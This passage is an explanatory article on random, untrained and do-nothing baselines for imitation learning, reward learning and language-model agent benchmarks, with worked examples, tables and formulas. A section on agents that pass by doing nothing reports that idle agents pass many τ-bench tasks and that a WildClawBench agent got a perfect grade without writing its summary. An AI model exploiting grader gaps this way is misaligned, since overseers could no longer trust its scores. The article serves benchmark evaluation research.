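# Random-policy baselines for imitation and reward learning, and why untrained agents sometimes score well under learned rewards

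## Learned rewards, random policies and the two ways of scoring them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number it receives after each action. For a board game, a programmer can write a rule that sets the reward, such as one point for a win and zero otherwise. Nobody has a rule that captures what counts as clearing a table or merging into motorway traffic well, so researchers infer a reward for these tasks from recordings of a human expert or from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. Some methods infer the behaviour directly from such data and never produce a reward.

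A score from such a system is hard to interpret on its own, because learned rewards have no natural units and some tasks give substantial reward for very little skill. Researchers usually compare it with a random-policy baseline, which is the score of an untrained agent that chooses its actions at random. Ho and Ermon found in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) that two established methods did consistently worse than uniformly random actions on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

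### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way, and a policy's score is its expected return, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write with the reward function as a subscript:

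$$G_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The subscript matters because a policy's return depends on the reward function. The true reward $R$ defines the intended task. Researchers withhold it from the learner and use it only to check results. The learned reward $\hat{R}$ is the function a method infers from the human data.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) includes a three-state task small enough to work out by hand. The states can be pictured as three squares in a row: start, middle and goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the middle. From there it can step back to the start or on to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for any other move, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a limit of 100 moves. An expert reaches the goal on its second move, for a return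 of 0.90. A random policy chooses between the two moves in the middle square with equal probability, so it often arrives later and averages 0.76. A pacing policy, which always steps back, gets 0.

A random policy differs from an untrained one, which *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) defines as a neural network with randomly initialised weights that maps each state to an action. In the three-square task, such a network always makes the same move in the middle square. Depending on that move, it either matches the expert exactly or moves back and forth until the time limit, and neither outcome gives it the coin-tossing policy's 0.76.

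### From human data to a policy or a reward

Behavioural cloning trains a policy without using a reward. It treats the expert's recording as a list of state–action pairs and trains a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train a classifier on labelled photographs. Two pairs would be enough for the three-square task. On longer tasks, a small error takes the agent into states that the expert never visited, where the network has no examples and makes larger errors. According to Ho and Ermon, this compounding is why cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Because cloning produces only a policy, it provides no learned reward for scoring agents.

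Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that best explains an expert's behaviour, but many explain it equally well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain the observations, since every policy is optimal under it. Methods therefore add a principle for choosing among rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL, for instance, seeks a reward under which the expert beats all other policies, even when the others get a bonus for acting unpredictably. Some ambiguity remains however much data there is, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. A learned return of 50 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another policy's return under the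 same reward.

Older IRL methods had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, instead trains two networks together, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs $D$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. (In Ho and Ermon's own convention, $D$ is high for the learner.) Each round begins by running the policy to collect fresh behaviour. The discriminator then trains to distinguish that behaviour from the expert's, and the policy trains on a reward that rises with $D$. If training succeeds, the policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert, and even a perfect discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement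 Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) therefore describes GAIL's discriminator as unsuitable as a reward.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the contest but leaves something usable behind. It builds the discriminator from a learned function $f$ and the policy's own probability of taking the action:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \log D - \log(1 - D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

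The policy trains on the expression on the right as its reward, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still gives it in the same form. When $D$ settles at 0.5, this training reward is zero for every action, while $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. So anyone who scores agents with "the AIRL reward" has to say which of the two they mean. Fu and colleagues also split $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term, which lets the reward term depend on the state alone. In one test, they moved the wall of a maze after learning the reward, and a new agent consistently reached the goal only with this state-only version.

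Preference comparison asks less of people, who need only recognise good behaviour when they see it. In the version by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A network $\hat{R}$ assigns a reward to each step, and the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking from paired comparisons, turns the two totals into a predicted choice:

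$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(1)} + e^{\hat{R}(2)}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(1)$ and $\hat{R}(2)$ are the totals of the learned reward over each clip. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the model predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training fits the network to the recorded choices by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what people chose. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which concerns self-driving cars, fits its reward the same way but writes the formula as a sigmoid of the difference between the totals.

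The predictions depend only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change them if the clips are of equal length. Comparisons of such clips therefore cannot determine the level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalize theirs to average zero.

The methods also differ in how much incompetent behaviour their training data contain. Preference learning starts with clips from an untrained policy, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also describes, so people rank clumsy behaviour from the outset. Expert demonstrations don't include any clumsy behaviour. Coverage is the range of states and actions in the training data, and a learned reward has to extrapolate to score behaviour outside that range.

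### Two measurements

A policy can be scored by running it for a number of episodes and adding up the rewards. The total measures how well the policy does the task if the rewards come from $R$, and how well it scores under the learned reward if they come from $\hat{R}$. Both totals are called return, and their training curves can look similar.

Most published comparisons report the return under the true reward. In simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from their agents, trained them on 700 human comparisons, and then used the true reward to show that they nearly matched agents trained on it directly. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *IMITATION*, a software library of these methods, report true returns for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot: –60 for a random policy, 2,631 for the expert, 2,243 for behavioural cloning and 2,671 for GAIL. On Ant,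 their AIRL agent had learned almost nothing, scoring –110 compared with –356 for the random policy and 2,408 for the expert.

This tests the learned reward only indirectly, because the score also depends on a training run. Gleave and colleagues call it the rollout method and point out that a good reward can look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. They also describe how a bad reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

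Computing the return under the learned reward requires no training run and no access to the true reward, which rarely exists outside a benchmark. But this return can disagree completely with the true return. Suppose a method learns from the expert's demonstration in the three-square task to assign a reward of 1 to each move the expert made and 0 to the step back. This seems a reasonable summary of the demonstration.

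| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Random | 0.76 | 2.44 |
| Pacing | 0 | 5.26 |

The ranking is now reversed. The pacing policy earns a reward of 1 every time it steps forward from the start, and it never reaches the square where the rewards stop. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every move does not affect any comparison between equal-length clips, but it changes the learned returns to 0, –0.76 and –4.74, and the expert ranks first again.

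Which measurement to use depends on the question and on how the agent was trained, if it was trained at all. It may have trained on an informative reward, which carries evidence about the task, or on a trivial reward, such as zero, a constant or random numbers.

| Agent | Judged by the true reward | Judged by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | Does training on this reward produce the intended behaviour? | Did the training algorithm manage to raise this reward? |
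| Trained on a trivial reward | Does the task need a learned reward at all? | Does the learned reward give high marks to behaviour that it had no part in shaping? |
| Untrained (random, idle or a fresh network) | How much does the task pay for no skill? | Does the learned reward place incompetent behaviour below competent behaviour? |

Mistakes come from using the wrong cell to answer a question. A curve of learned return that rises during training belongs in the top right cell, and it shows that the optimiser works. An agent that learned to pace under the three-square reward above would produce such a curve, rising to 5.26.

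### High scores without learning

Two of these cells regularly give results that look like bugs. One is the true return of agents trained on a trivial reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) measured this in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. On recordings of a middling Hopper agent, training with the true reward gave a return of 1,152. Replacing every reward with the dataset's average gave 1,193, and replacing every reward with zero gave 964, while a random policy scored 18. Most of the skill was evidently in the recordings, and the algorithm copied it even when the reward was uninformative.

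The rules of the environment can also lead an agent to perform well under an uninformative reward. In the three-square task, a reward of –1 for every move carries no information about where the goal is, yet an agent trained on it walks straight there because reaching the goal is the quickest way to end the penalties. Using an untrained GAIL discriminator as the reward, Kostrikov and colleagues got about a third of the expert's return on Hopper. A high true return is therefore weak evidence for a learned reward until someone has tried the task without one.

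The other odd result is that an agent that never trained can earn a high learned return. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the Atari game Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing and scored no points earned a higher average learned return than the best trained agent in the comparison. Such a reward can still reflect something about the task. In the middle square, the three-square reward is higher for the right move than for the wrong one, yet pacing still earns the higher return because a return depends on how long an episode lasts as well as on how good each move is.

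## Choosing untrained baselines and putting scores on a common scale

Different kinds of untrained agent earn different scores. Most comparisons use an agent that picks each action uniformly at random. Researchers can also use a network with random weights, the best of thousands of such networks, or an agent that always does nothing (the no-op policy). The hardest baseline to beat depends on the task, and beating only a weak one is little evidence that a method works well.

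### Four untrained agents

Uniformly random actions tend to cancel out. An agent that takes 100 equal steps in random directions typically ends up only about 10 steps from where it began, because distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. An untrained network gives similar actions in similar states. A single step rarely changes the state much, so the agent keeps doing roughly what it did before. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* proves that, when the network and the environment both respond smoothly, the agent at first moves in an almost straight line. If it did so for 100 steps, it could end up nearly 100 steps from where it began.

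The same study put a barrier with a narrow gap in the agent's way. Agents that kept one network throughout often missed the gap because they held their course. Agents that drew new weights at every step wandered and got through, but slowly. This was a toy model without gravity or falls, so it supports only a rule of thumb. An untrained network is probably harder to beat if the task rewards covering ground, and random actions are probably harder to beat if it rewards trying different things near the start. Networks with different weights can also score very differently, as in the three-square task, so an untrained-network baseline needs many networks.

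When the reward penalizes activity, doing nothing is a harder baseline to beat than acting randomly. The standard Ant task gives the robot 1 point per step for staying upright and subtracts half the sum of its squared motor commands. If a policy draws each of the eight motor commands uniformly between –1 and 1, the penalty averages 1.33 points per step. Over 1,000 steps, a random policy should score about –330, close to the –356 that Gleave and colleagues measured. A robot that stood still would incur no penalty and score about 1,000.

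Guessing weights at random and keeping the best network is usually the strongest of the four baselines. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tried this on five classic control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. For each of three tiny network designs, the largest with two layers of four units, they drew 10,000 sets of weights and ran every network for 20 episodes without training. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the simplest networks averaged above the 195 points (out of 200) needed to solve the task. If each guess succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ guesses succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so 100 guesses would solve CartPole about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial, and a high score on it is poor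 evidence for any learning method.

Their other tasks were harder to solve by guessing. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best network solved the version with continuous controls (96 points against a threshold of 90) and narrowly missed the threshold on the standard version (–120 against –110). On Pendulum it fell far short, with –635 against –140. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) extended the approach to simulated robots and used trained agents to check how well such measurements predict a task's difficulty.

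Picking the best of 10,000 networks, however, required the true reward from 200,000 episodes, which an imitation learner never sees. Its score therefore measures how easily crude search can solve the task, whereas the other three baselines measure how much reward an agent gets without skill. The top score also partly reflects luck, so anyone who reports it should rerun the network on fresh episodes. Small design choices can also change the results. On Mountain Car, about one in a thousand of the largest networks scored –149 or better, but when Oller and colleagues gave the units a bias term, a constant added to their input, that score threshold dropped to –200, the lowest possible score.

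### The normalised score

A return of 722 on one task and 276 on another cannot be compared directly. The usual remedy is to place each score on a line between the random policy and the expert:

$$\text{normalised score}(\pi) = \frac{G_R(\pi) - G_R(\text{random})}{G_R(\text{expert}) - G_R(\text{random})}$$

On the normalized scale, the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, or 100 if the result is a percentage. Multiplying all returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the normalized scores. On Ant, Gleave and colleagues' AIRL agent (–110) covered 246 of the 2,764 points between the random policy (–356) and the expert (2,408), or 9%. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent scored 722, the random policy –22 and the expert 2,673, which gives the agent a normalized score of 28%.

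The table shows all of their results with the formula applied. It includes DAgger, a form of cloning in which the expert also labels states that the learner reaches.

| | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy (return) | –356 | –272 | –60 | 1 | –22 |
| Expert (return) | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 90% | 88% | 101% | 99% | 99% |
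| AIRL | 9% | 99% | 102% | 93% | 28% |
| Behavioural cloning | 84% | 99% | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| DAgger | 97% | 119% | 19% | 97% | 100% |

AIRL's raw score is higher on Walker (722) than on Swimmer (276), but its normalised score is much lower (28% against 93%). Its normalised scores average 66% over the five tasks, though none is close to that figure, so an average cannot replace the separate results.

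Dividing by the expert's score does not work. On Ant, AIRL would get –5%, which looks worse than no skill, although it beat the random policy. When every score is negative, worse agents get higher ratios. A Mountain Car agent that never leaves the valley scores –200, which is 182% of the –110 needed to solve the task. The ratio also overstates skill where random behaviour earns a lot. In the three-square task, the random policy gets 84% of the expert's return.

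The normalised score also has weaknesses. DAgger scores 119% on Half Cheetah, so the expert is a reference point rather than an upper limit. When the random policy and the expert have similar scores, normalising magnifies small differences. The pacing policy in the three-square task, for example, falls below –500%. A score of zero means only that a policy does as well as random actions. By the arithmetic above, an Ant that stood still would score about 49%, five times AIRL's score. In a task like this, the no-op score belongs in the table as well.

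### How much of the difference is noise

Gleave and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds and collected about 50 episodes per run. On Ant, their 95% confidence intervals are –110 ± 37 for AIRL and –356 ± 22 for the random policy. These intervals are far apart, so AIRL's 9% is small but real. Combining the two errors gives a range of roughly 7% to 10%.

The sample size for such an interval is the number of training runs, because all 50 episodes from one run share the same policy. If its training went badly, they will all be bad. For $n$ runs whose average returns have standard deviation $s$, the interval is the mean plus or minus $t \cdot s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. For the same $s$, three runs give an interval twice as wide as five.

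A random policy needs no training, so running more episodes takes little compute and there is little reason to report an imprecise baseline. On Walker, the random policy scored –22 ± 63. That uncertainty is about 2% of the distance to the expert's score, which is too small to matter there, but it would matter on a task where the random and expert scores are closer together. A method's score may really differ from the random policy's even if their intervals overlap, so the better test is an interval for the difference itself. If that interval includes zero, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the method learned anything useful.

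Researchers also have to measure the baseline in the same version of the environment they use to test the method. Shin and colleagues reported a score of 18 for a random policy on Hopper, while Gleave and colleagues reported –60 on a version that doesn't end the episode when the robot falls. Copying a random policy's score from another paper can therefore shift the zero point of the scale without anyone noticing.

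### Tasks that people judge

Some tasks have no true reward to compute, so people have to compare the agents directly. The MineRL BASALT competition, for example, set four tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, building a scenic waterfall, penning animals and building a house that fits into a village. Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The organisers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games that estimates each player's skill from wins, losses and draws. They then subtracted the group's mean and divided by its standard deviation or 1, whichever was larger.

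*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for ten teams and a behavioural-cloning baseline, but not for a random agent. (One team, NotYourRL, did use random play as training examples for its reward model.) Three teams averaged below the baseline's –0.21, but without a random agent's score, readers can't tell whether those teams were slightly worse than a decent agent or no better than random key presses. The house-building scores are even harder to interpret because they all lie between –0.12 and 0.18, which would be true whether every agent was competent or none was. Shah and colleagues point out that the scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared.

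The 2022 organisers added a random agent as a lower bound and two expert human players as an upper bound. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, recruited judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and required a written reason for each choice. They discarded 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 from 65 people. The judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, down from 80% the year before. The change of platform may explain part of the drop.

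| Agent (2022) | Average score | Rescaled: random = 0, humans = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | 2.43 and 2.17 | 100 (their average) |
| GoUp, first place | 0.73 | 57 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.13 | 41 |
| Behavioural-cloning baseline | –0.32 | 28 |
| KABasalt, lowest listed team | –0.38 | 27 |
| Random agent | –1.35 | 0 |

All 11 listed teams scored above the random agent on every task. The closest was a waterfall score of –0.76, against –1.29 for random play. The listed teams were only the stronger entries among the 63 that took part. The rescaled numbers also reflect how reliably judges preferred an agent, so GoUp's 57 does not mean it completed 57% of what a human would.

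Competitors could also beat the random agent without learning anything from the competition's human data, because they could start from Video PreTraining (VPT), a large model already able to move around and explore in Minecraft. VPT without further training would be the natural zero point for measuring what that data added, but the organisers did not include it among the rated agents.

Researchers can use a random agent to test the judging as well as the competitors. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a dataset built from the same ratings, advise checking that the random agent scores poorly on every question except which player did the least harm. They also measured the tone of the judges' written reasons, which would fail as a score because it did not reliably separate the random agent from second-placed UniTeam. In comparisons involving the random agent, 63% of the reasons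 were positive, against 66% for UniTeam, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The no-op policy has been the most revealing baseline for language-model agents. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in 2024, a language model acts as a customer-service agent and can look up and change records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, checks the replies for certain text. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent also produces by quitting immediately.

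Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. There are only 50 airline tasks, so the gap is one or two tasks, and the safe conclusion is that the GPT-4o agent did no better than the do-nothing agent. The do-nothing agent also behaves identically every time, so its score stays at 38% however many successes in a row the benchmark requires, whereas a less consistent agent's score falls. Another trivial agent, which printed all the data it could reach, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

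*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 language models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven models scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including GPT-5 with 30% and DeepSeek R1 with 10%. On a scale where the do-nothing agent is 0 and a perfect score is 100, Opus 4.1 gets 26 and GPT-5 gets –13. GPT-5's negative score doesn't mean it had less skill than the do-nothing agent, because that agent gets full marks on tasks that require no change and zero on the rest. A real agent can complete some bookings and still lose points by making changes it should have refused. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that require none would show this directly.

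Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where the language model that grades answers accepted an empty reply wherever the expected answer was "N/A". *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent on another benchmark, WildClawBench, that read the chapter it had to summarise and then stopped without writing anything. The grading software gave it a perfect score, even though the software's own validity check had marked the submission invalid. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers now includes reporting the results of trivial agents, which τ-bench, WebArena and several other benchmarks had not published.

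Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, with corrected answers and clearer policies for both airline and retail tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard now offers the other 26 separately. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release added corrections from outside audits and tightened the grading. These repairs mostly target wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, but an idle agent can still pass a task whose correct outcome is a refusal, even when the answer key is perfect. Users of the new versions should therefore run an idle agent before they interpret a score.

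Some newer benchmarks build this check in. *Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 tasks in the business software Odoo, runs its grader on the untouched starting state, which earns zero on every task. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns the idea into a rule for any metric $f$:

$$f(a_{\varnothing}) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

Here $a_{\varnothing}$ is the do-nothing agent, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference agent and $\varepsilon$ is a margin. If a metric fails, developers should not publish it as a headline result or train a system against it. Applying the rule revealed a serious error in the project's own migration of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, where an empty migration had outscored the real agent on every headline metric published until then. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code and gave a full similarity score when both were empty,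 and the Oracle code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases.

A benchmark can also leave its random baseline above zero, provided that users know what the baseline score is. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, a script that pressed random valid keys averaged 31 on the composite score over 100 sessions. Part of this score came from the script always finishing the experiment, which earns full marks on one component. In an earlier run, random responses had passed four criteria too easily, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped the other.

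*Navital Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Indian administrative and customer-service work, requires agents in its customer-support tasks to give a reason code with their decision, so they can't pass by refusing without reading the order. The developers also require that agents that submit nothing, always refuse or always give the most common answer solve no more than 25% of tasks. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant-payment system, these three agents solved 0, 0 and 2. Low scores for these agents show that an agent can't do well without doing the work, but they don't guarantee that a benchmark can distinguish careful work from careless work. On the public set of tasks about goods and services tax, a scripted agent that read everything but made two careless slips still scored 80%.

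## Testing whether the task needs a learned reward

An agent that beats every untrained baseline has some skill, but that skill may not have come from the learned reward. To check, researchers keep the data and the algorithm fixed, replace every learned reward with an uninformative or wrong one, retrain the agent, and score it under the true reward. If the score hardly drops, good results on that task are not evidence that a learned reward works.

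Four replacement rewards are common. Zeros remove the reward. A constant, usually the dataset's average reward, treats every step alike, but longer episodes accumulate more of it, so it still carries some information when episode lengths differ. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have the same problem, because they average 0.5 per step, and they also add noise. The negated true reward is highest for the worst behaviour, so an agent that still does well under it is hardly using the reward. The control also works for agents that act while they train, as with the untrained GAIL discriminator that produced a third of the expert's return on Hopper.

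### Seventeen datasets without their rewards

Shin and colleagues ran the control on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Each dataset's name gives the task and the source of the recordings, so hopper-medium contains the middling Hopper agent's attempts described earlier, and hopper-random contains random actions. They trained four offline algorithms on each dataset with the true rewards, then with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and then with every reward set to zero, using three random seeds. The table shows some of the returns for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected.

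| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| halfcheetah-random | –285.8 | –48.3 | –49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | –285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
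| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much performance depends on the true reward. If $T$, $A$ and $Z$ are the returns with the true, average and zero rewards, and $U$ is the random policy's return, then

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(T - \max(A, Z, U),\ 0\big)}{T - \min(A, Z, U)} \times 100\%$$

In maze2d-umaze, an agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed goal. The best score without the true reward is 56.5 and the worst is 49.5. These are 47.9 and 54.9 below the score with the true reward, so the degradation is 47.9 / 54.9, or 87%. On hopper-medium, the agent trained with the average reward scored higher than the one trained with the true reward, so the degradation is 0%.

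The column that Shin and colleagues label only "RANDOM" must show the scores of a random policy, which needs no training, rather than those of an agent trained on random rewards. It lists –285.8 for all five Half Cheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and the same numbers recur in the tables for the other three algorithms. The score of an agent trained on random rewards would change with the data and the algorithm. Shin and colleagues also use "a random policy" as the zero point when they normalise their other results.

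In maze2d-medium and flow-merge-random, the random policy outscored both agents trained on trivial rewards, so that is the score a learned reward has to beat. The maze recordings show the ball travelling to other goals, so copying them can take it away from the right one. The result is harder to explain in flow-merge-random, a task about directing traffic where two roads join, because its recordings are random. Leaving the random policy out of the formula would raise the flow-merge-random figure from 58% to 99%.

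Shin and colleagues used a 20% threshold to choose datasets for testing learned rewards, and kept five. The two mazes and flow-merge-random easily exceed it. Halfcheetah-random is borderline, at 19.98% before rounding. The fifth is kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm handles kitchen objects. Its printed scores are 0.3 for both the true reward and the zero reward, which gives 0%, but the table lists 25%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 0.333 and 0.25 would give 25%. Rounding cannot explain kitchen-mixed, where the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula gives 0% for any scores that round to those figures, but the table lists 16.7%.

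A low percentage can also mean that the algorithm failed under every reward. On hopper-expert, AWR scored 572 with the true reward, about half its score on the middling agent's recordings, and 617 with the average reward. The degradation is 0%, but none of these agents came close to expert performance. BEAR, another of the four algorithms, scored high on halfcheetah-expert with every reward: 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average and 10,628 with zeros.

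The result depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 3,141 on halfcheetah-random with the true reward and –159 with the better of the two trivial rewards. The formula above gives a degradation of 96% for CQL, compared with 20% for AWR on the same data. The appendix tables for the other algorithms divide by the size of the true-reward score instead, which inflates the percentage when that score is near zero. For example, one entry is 392% where the main formula gives 31%. Researchers therefore need to run the control with the algorithm they plan to use.

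In the same experiments, Shin and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons and put the scores on a scale where the random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. Their best method scored 93.5 on maze2d-umaze and 93.6 on hopper-medium. On the same scale, the control, which gives every step the average reward, scores 13 on maze2d-umaze and 104 on hopper-medium. The learned reward therefore accounts for most of the maze score, but it did worse than the control on Hopper.

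### Why a wrong reward can be enough

AWR weights each recorded action by an exponential of how much better than expected the outcome was. If all rewards are zero, no outcome is better or worse than expected, so every weight is 1 and AWR becomes behavioural cloning. If all rewards equal a positive constant, longer recordings get more weight. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer recordings are usually better, which probably explains why using the average reward beat using zero on hopper-medium.

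Shin and colleagues suggested that offline algorithms in general resemble cloning, so expert recordings are enough to produce expert behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, because some agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than their data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this independently and learned of the earlier result only after submitting. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including ATAC, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL). The table gives some of their normalised scores, as percentages.

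| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium (data 44.3, cloning 53.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay (data 15.0, cloning 26.7) | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

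On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with every wrong reward than with the true one, and about twice as high as the recordings it learned from. With every reward set to zero, ATAC's robot stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the recordings.

Li and colleagues' explanation begins with the pessimism built into most offline algorithms. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so it may overestimate the value of an action missing from the recordings because no data contradict the estimate. Pessimistic algorithms guard against this by assigning a low value to whatever the data do not cover.

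This precaution can outweigh the reward. Suppose every reward lies between –1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that no return can be lower than –100. If the algorithm values a step outside the data at –1,000, staying inside is better whatever the rewards are. The algorithm then behaves as if it were maximising the reward in the dataset under the constraint that the agent never leaves the recorded states and actions. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Unlike a clone, which copies the action recorded in its present state even if the recordings break off two steps later, a pessimistic algorithm looks ahead and avoids that path.

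Staying inside the data produces good behaviour only if the data are biased in the right direction. In hopper-medium, the return of a recording is almost proportional to its length, because bad attempts end in a fall. Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall, so the only way to stay inside the data for long is to keep hopping.

They illustrate the mechanism with a grid world in which touching a key earns 1 and touching lava earns –1. The mediocre recordings used for training end at once if the agent touches lava and otherwise run to the time limit, except that an agent can stay at the key forever once it gets there. The algorithm starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the data. It assigns the lowest possible return to any recording shorter than a full episode, and the longest recordings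 are the ones that reached the key. The trained agent goes to the key even with zero, random or negated rewards, while the behavioural clone fails.

The general result, stated informally, assumes that the data cover everything the best policy $\pi^*$ does. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are positively biased, the policy $\hat\pi$ learned from any reward in a given class satisfies

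$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi) \le O(\iota)$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\iota$ shrinks to zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow. Data count as $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any reward in the class, comes within $\epsilon$ of the best true return. Much of the conclusion is already in that definition. What the proof adds is that many existing algorithms approximately solve the constrained problem, although nobody designed them to. It covers ATAC but not IQL or CQL, and those two were also less consistent in the experiments.

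To measure the bias of a real dataset, Li and colleagues train on the three wrong rewards and take the worst result:

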